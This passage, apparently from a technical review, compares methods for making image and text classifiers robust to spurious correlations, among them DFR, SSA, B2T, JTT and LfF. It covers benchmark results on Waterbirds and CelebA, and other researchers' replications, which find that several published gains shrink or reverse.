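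DFR assumes that a biased classifier has learned the right features but gives too much weight to misleading ones. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a classifier on Waterbirds-style pictures and then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even for a classifier whose training pictures all had the typical background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks could already recognise the birds, though their earlier training on a large general photo collection probably helped.

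The two methods are close in accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

They differ much more in computing time. On one graphics processor, each of SSA's three predictors took two hours on CelebA and Group DRO took another twelve, so SSA took 1.5 times as long as Group DRO alone. On Waterbirds, the predictors took nine hours in total and Group DRO took 2.3, so SSA took almost five times as long. DFR fits a simple linear classifier with one setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this takes minutes even with 1.2 million images, once the network has computed their features.

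DFR is therefore the more practical choice for most purposes when the whole validation set is available, but SSA may be better when labels are very scarce. With 5% of CelebA's validation labels, DFR's balanced set would hold only 32 photographs, eight from each group, while SSA would still train its final classifier on the whole training set.

Some of DFR's benefit may not require group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* that last-layer retraining can work surprisingly well without these labels, and that balancing the classes alone sometimes brings a significant gain. On CelebA, that would mean using equal numbers of blond and non-blond people and ignoring gender.

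### What group labels leave out

SSA needs fewer labels, but someone still has to know the bias attribute and label it in some examples. Nam and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work.

In their ethics statement, they warn readers not to take worst-group accuracy as a "measure of justice". Good results for every group can give a "false sense of morality", they write, because treating groups equally is not the same as treating individuals fairly. They also mention gerrymandering, where the choice of groups can conceal unequal treatment. For example, a classifier might be 90% accurate on blond men overall but much less accurate on older blond men, and the four usual CelebA groups would not reveal it.

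### Finding the cue in captions

B2T looks for the name of the cue in descriptions of a classifier's mistakes. It needs a trained classifier and a set of images with target labels, and works through one class at a time:

1. Collect the images of that class that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Have a captioning model describe each of them in a sentence.
3. Extract the most prominent words and short phrases from the captions.
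4. Use CLIP to check whether each keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

If a hair-colour classifier often misses blond men, "man" should turn up repeatedly in the captions of its mistakes on blond people. The score in the last step is

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(a;D)=\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where a is the keyword, D_wrong and D_correct are the misclassified and correctly classified images of the class, and sim is the average similarity between the keyword and the images. CLIP turns both words and images into lists of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them.

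A word that fits every image of the class scores near zero. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, "bird" scored −0.09 for waterbirds, while "bamboo forest" scored 3.61. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" −1.63. The difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2, so the published scores have evidently been scaled up, probably by 100.

Kim and colleagues report that for waterbirds the score has a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy on the images that match a keyword. This is weaker support than it sounds because their accuracy measure also uses CLIP to decide how well each image matches the keyword. Both quantities therefore largely reflect how CLIP rates the correctly and incorrectly classified images.

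B2T also suggested cues in datasets without a known bias. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, "flower" was a keyword for pictures of ants that the classifier mistook for bees. The classifier seems to have used the flower as evidence of a bee, since bees appear on flowers more often than ants do. In household photographs from countries with different income levels, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", because wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark spaces.

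A keyword can also reveal mislabelled images. Among ImageNet pictures labelled "fly", the keyword "bee" picked out photographs that showed bees. The classifier had identified these correctly, so training it to match their wrong labels would have made it worse.

The search takes little computing time. Captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation images took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and extracting and scoring the keywords took less than a minute.

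### Training with keywords as group names

Once B2T has found "man", CLIP can sort the training images into groups by comparing each one with short descriptions with and without the word. Kim and colleagues then ran Group DRO on these groups, as SSA does with its pseudo-labels.

| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
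| Standard training | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Group DRO with B2T groups | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

Training with B2T's groups worked as well as training with the true ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the true labels may explain why it did slightly better. That is possible on CelebA, where people labelled the photographs, but less convincing on Waterbirds, where the dataset's creators chose each background. The differences are under one point and may be due to chance.

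The process still involved people. For Waterbirds, someone had to recognise that keywords such as "forest" and "bamboo" both described land backgrounds and belonged in one group. Kim and colleagues also chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation images, which requires some kind of group labels for those images too. They present B2T as an aid to human judgement and leave the final decision on each keyword to the user.

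CLIP and the captioning model also have to be able to recognize the cue. Both were trained largely on web images, and Kim and colleagues warn that the models may do badly on medical and satellite images. A general captioning model would probably identify a chest X-ray but leave out the metal token in the corner.

### Keywords without human oversight

CelebA and Waterbirds each have one well-known cue that is easy to put into words. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) tried B2T on ImageNet, where nobody had listed the cues in advance. A person using their own system, Clarify, sees correctly and incorrectly classified images side by side and writes a short description of what goes wrong. The system then retrains the classifier to do well both on images that match the description and on those that do not.

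Clarify's developers used it to find 31 cues in ImageNet. For example, their classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed those on cars. When they ran B2T on these classes, its top keyword never matched their description, and its top ten keywords included the description for only five of the 31.

Many keywords, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, just restated the class. Others covered only a few pictures, and "street lamp", the top keyword for spotlights, applied to only one.

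The keywords also did not improve the classifier. When Lee and colleagues retrained it on groups formed from B2T's top keyword for each class, accuracy on the harder groups fell from 45.2% to 44.3%. With the descriptions people wrote in Clarify, it rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Before retraining, the classifier was also much less accurate on the harder groups people had found than on those found with keywords.

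The comparison was uneven, because Clarify's own developers wrote the descriptions and B2T had only 50 validation images per class. Kim and colleagues had used ImageNet's training set, with about 1,280 images per class, which makes it less likely that a keyword is based on a single picture. But a larger sample would not stop B2T from proposing "goat" for a bighorn sheep, a keyword that a person would reject at once.

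Vitry and colleagues likewise write that such methods often need manual validation. Lee and colleagues still use automatic captions to suggest keywords when they apply Clarify to ImageNet, but a person decides which keywords describe a real problem.

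## Do the methods hold up when other researchers test them?

Most of the outside evidence concerns LfF, which other researchers often compare with their own new methods. Liu and colleagues ran one of the first such tests when they proposed Just Train Twice (JTT).

### Training twice instead of side by side

JTT keeps LfF's central idea but trains its two networks one after the other. The first trains normally, but only for a limited number of passes through the data. The second then trains from scratch on the whole dataset, plus many extra copies of each training example that the first network misclassifies.

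JTT is simpler than LfF. It needs no special loss to make the first network biased, because stopping early leaves many bias-conflicting examples misclassified. Its list of misclassified examples also stays fixed, whereas LfF's weights change throughout training. Keeping the list fixed seems to matter, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues redrew the list every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% when they redrew it every 50.

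JTT had the higher worst-group accuracy on all four datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

LfF's gain on CelebA is large, but on the two text datasets it is only one or two points.

JTT's list mixes bias-conflicting examples with many others. On CelebA it contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of it. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about three-quarters of the list were blond women, whose hair colour the misleading cue predicts correctly. Blond people of either gender are rare in the data, so some of JTT's benefit probably comes from balancing the two hair colours. Similar examples helped on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers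 removed waterbirds on water from the list.

### Choosing settings without group labels

All these figures depend on settings that Liu and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on validation examples with group labels. They then chose settings again by average accuracy, which requires only target labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
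|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

So LfF can train without bias labels, but it needed them here to reach a high worst-group accuracy. Someone had to identify the misleading cue and label it in the validation set, which is the work LfF was meant to avoid. It is unclear from the original paper how much its results depended on such choices. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) point out in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* that the paper fixes q, which controls how biased the first network becomes, at 0.7 and gives no details on model selection.

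Choosing settings by average accuracy has the same problem as training on average loss. Blond men are so rare that a small drop in accuracy for the large groups can outweigh a big gain for blond men, and the search then rejects the better setting.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, identify another problem, deciding when to stop training. In their Waterbirds experiment, accuracy on bias-aligned examples fell temporarily as the network learned the bias-conflicting ones. Average accuracy fell too, so a developer who stops training at that point may stop too soon.

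The drop in LfF's accuracy looks less serious because standard training also does worse when it is tuned without group labels. The 72.6% for standard training on Waterbirds also came from tuning for the worst group. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned every method by average accuracy instead, standard training reached only 44.9%.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, followed the same rule with a different kind of classifier, the concept bottleneck model. It first scores an image for features that people can interpret, then predicts the class from those scores. In this test the features were recurring image patches. They used Waterbirds and MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in which the indoor or outdoor setting is the misleading cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy in both studies.

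| Study | Dataset | Standard training | LfF | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Waterbirds | 44.9% | 51.1% | 44.5% |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | CelebA, 15% of training images | 34.8% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Coloured digits, odd or even | 56.0% | 3.0% | 79.3% |
| Enouen and Galhotra | Waterbirds | 71.9% | 75.4% | 71.7% |
| Enouen and Galhotra | MetaShift | 52.4% | 56.0% | 51.9% |

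On photographs, LfF gained between three and seven points over standard training in both studies, while JTT gained three points at most. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, found a similar gain for LfF on CelebA, from 37.9% to 43.3%, when they chose the stopping point without gender labels. These gains are modest and each rests on about three training runs, but all three studies found them. The failure on odd and even digits shows that LfF can also do serious harm.

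Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calculated that the best value of q they tried would have given LfF about 67% on the worst CelebA group, instead of the 40% it got when q was chosen by average accuracy. The mean over all the values was 45.6%, so on this dataset choosing q at random would on average have worked better than choosing it by average accuracy.

Enouen and Galhotra got better results than LfF by using human judgement. They asked six people to mark image patches that showed something irrelevant, such as the background, and retrained the model to rely less on those patches. Worst-group accuracy reached 79.4% on Waterbirds, four points above LfF, and 57.3% on MetaShift.

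### Better-trained baselines

A new method can also look good because its creators compared it with a weak classifier trained in the standard way. Shrestha and colleagues tested seven debiasing methods against standard training. They used the same network for every method on a given dataset and chose all settings by unbiased accuracy on validation data. On CelebA, LfF had an unbiased accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for standard training. Nam and colleagues had reported 84.24% for LfF and 70.25% for standard training.

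Both numbers changed, and the baseline changed more. Shrestha and colleagues also write that they could not replicate the published LfF results. With q at 0.7, LfF reached 86% on the rarest group but did badly on the others. The best unbiased accuracy came from a q of 0.1, which makes the first network much less biased. They ran each method only once on CelebA, so the 2.5-point gap between LfF and standard training is weak evidence that LfF is worse. It matters more that they found nothing close to the original 14-point gain.

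LfF also lost its advantage over standard training on BAR, the dataset of actions and places that Nam and colleagues built. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports 62.1% for LfF, close to the original 63.0%, but 68.5% for standard training, compared with 51.9% in the LfF paper. LfF was therefore 6 points behind standard training, rather than 11 points ahead.

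Do and colleagues did confirm LfF's results on artificial data. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, it raised accuracy from 80.2% to 93.4% on Colored MNIST and from 28.0% to 42.0% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. On versions of CelebA that they had made more biased, the results were erratic:

| Bias-conflicting images | Standard training | LfF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| 1% | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 86.4% | 80.2% |

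LfF's advantage on digits and small objects is therefore well supported, while on photographs of people it depends heavily on the training set-up.

### Several misleading cues at once

Colored MNIST has one misleading cue, but a real dataset may have many. Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST to test methods against several at once. Each image is a grid of nine cells with the digit in one of them, and seven properties correlate with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each digit is assigned a value for each property, and each property matches its assigned value in 70% of the training images.

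LfF did best, with an unbiased accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 42.0% for standard training. None of the other six methods beat standard training. Group DRO averaged 27.2% when it had labels for one of the seven properties at a time, and it stayed below standard training even with labels for all seven. Each added property multiplies the number of groups by ten, so most groups soon have few examples or none. LfF avoids this problem because it doesn't use groups.

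Li and colleagues got the opposite result with two cues. In their Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of the background have separate colours. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%.

| Left colour | Right colour | Standard training | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matches | Does not match | 97.1% | 4.7% |
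| Does not match | Matches | 27.5% | 98.6% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Mean | | 57.4% | 52.0% |

The ordinary classifier relied mainly on the left colour. LfF stopped relying on it but switched to the right colour. Its biased network had learned only the left colour, which was the stronger cue, so LfF gave large weights to images with an unusual left colour. In most of those images the right colour still matched the digit, so LfF could easily use it instead.

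The two studies may disagree because the remaining cues differ in strength. In Biased MNIST, a network that stops relying on one cue is left with others that are right only 70% of the time, so it still benefits from learning the digit. In Multi-Color MNIST, the second cue is almost as reliable as the first. The studies also differ in tuning, since Li and colleagues kept the settings from LfF's original Colored MNIST experiments.

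Their own method, DebiAN, reached 72.0% on the same data. Like LfF, it alternates between two networks, but one of them searches for a way to split the images into two groups on which the current classifier performs as differently as possible. The search can therefore adjust when the classifier switches to a new cue, whereas LfF's biased network trains without any information about what the other network has learned. Even DebiAN got only 16.0% right when neither colour matched the digit.

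### Which distribution shifts the methods address

LfF and JTT, like Group DRO and the methods that build on it, only change how much each existing training example counts. They therefore suit distribution shifts that change the proportions of familiar groups, but not shifts that introduce new kinds of image.

Li and colleagues tested a broader shift by training classifiers on one collection of scene photographs, Places, and testing them on another, LSUN. Both sets covered the same ten categories, such as bedroom and classroom. LfF's accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 79.3% for standard training and 80.0% for DebiAN. Nobody had labelled the biases in Places, so we can't tell from this experiment whether LfF removed any of them. If it did, the benefit was smaller than the harm from giving many useful images little weight.

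Even a change in proportions may bring little gain outside the usual benchmarks. Shrestha and colleagues compared LfF with standard training on a collection of questions about pictures. Accuracy averaged over common and rare answers was 45.1% for LfF and 44.8% for standard training, in one run each.

### Weak and uncommon correlations

One reason for such results may be that real correlations differ from those in the benchmarks. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, describe the difference with two measures. The magnitude of a bias shows how far one value of the bias attribute, such as "male", changes the distribution of the target:

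$$\rho(a)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\,|\,a)}.$$

Here P(y) is the share of all examples with target y, and P(y | a) is the share among examples with the value a. If a tells nothing about the target, the two are equal and the magnitude is zero. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples whose value of a has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

$$\mathrm{Prv}=\sum_{a:\,\rho(a)>\theta}P(a).$$

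In CelebA's training set, 14.9% of people are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men and 24.2% of the women. The magnitude of the bias, using natural logarithms, is 0.18 for "male" and 0.03 for "female". At a threshold of 0.1, only "male" counts as biased, so the prevalence is 42%, the share of people who are men. The women would be bias-neutral, Kuang and colleagues' term for examples without a biased value. In a version of Colored MNIST where every colour predicts its digit 98% of the time, each colour has a magnitude of about 3.2 and the prevalence is 100%.

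At the same threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 15% for race and risk level in COMPAS, a set of scores that a commercial program gave to offenders. But they report that heavy make-up and gender in CelebA, which is also real data, follow the benchmark pattern.

They then trained LfF on versions of Colored MNIST with different kinds of bias. All figures are accuracies on a balanced test set, and the last column shows the results for their proposed correction.

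| Training data | Standard training | LfF | LfF with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten colours predict a digit, 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Only one colour does | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| All ten colours predict a digit, 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| No correlation | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF helped only in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmark. In the others, it made results more than 20 points worse. When colour is of little use, the biased network learns the digits themselves, so its loss becomes low on ordinary, informative images. The weighting formula treats a low loss as a sign of bias, so the main network learns little from those images.

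The correction cuts each image into patches and shuffles them before they reach the biased network. This destroys the digit's shape but leaves its colour, so the network can learn little besides colour. The correction nearly eliminated the damage on digits. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 without any correlation, it improved LfF only from 52.0% to 57.3%, well below the 67.9% of standard training. It also requires the developer to know that the target depends on shape and the misleading cue does not.

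LfF is meant for unknown biases, but a developer who doesn't know whether a dataset has a strong, widespread bias can't tell whether the method will help or harm.

### Later versions of the two-network idea

Several later methods keep a biased network but change how it guides the other one. Do and colleagues derive the weights from probability. They reason that if an example's target is common among examples with the same misleading cue, it should count for less, in inverse proportion to that probability. Since the cue is unknown, they estimate the probability with a biased network trained on LfF's generalised cross-entropy:

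$$w(x)=\min\!\left(\frac{1}{p_B(y\,|\,x)},\;\gamma\right),$$

where p_B is the biased network's probability for the correct label and γ is a cap on the weight. If 0.5% of images are bias-conflicting, each of them should have about 200 times the weight of the others. On Colored MNIST, a cap of 200 did give the best accuracy on those images. The method also beat standard training on BAR, 71.2% to 68.5%, and on all three versions of CelebA. But the best cap depends on how rare the exceptions are, which Do and colleagues acknowledge is unknown in practice.

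Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried to remove the settings altogether with a method called TAB. It records the loss on every training example throughout an ordinary training run, then uses these loss histories to split each class into two clusters. It repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new network on the balanced data. Without group labels, TAB's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 55.9%, compared with 51.1% for LfF. Both scored 40.0% on CelebA.

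Researchers have also tested LfF on data other than images. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested it as one of 13 methods for reducing gender bias in programs that recognise emotions in speech. They made the bias stronger by changing the mix of speakers, so that in one version of the training data men spoke 3,357 of the angry clips and women only 167. Because a clip can express several emotions, they replaced LfF's single correct label with the share of annotators who heard each emotion, and used those shares to weight each emotion's generalised cross-entropy before adding them up.

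Lin and colleagues train small classifier networks on top of a large speech model whose parameters stay fixed. Whether LfF's biased network learns gender before emotion therefore depends partly on how clearly the speech model already represents each.
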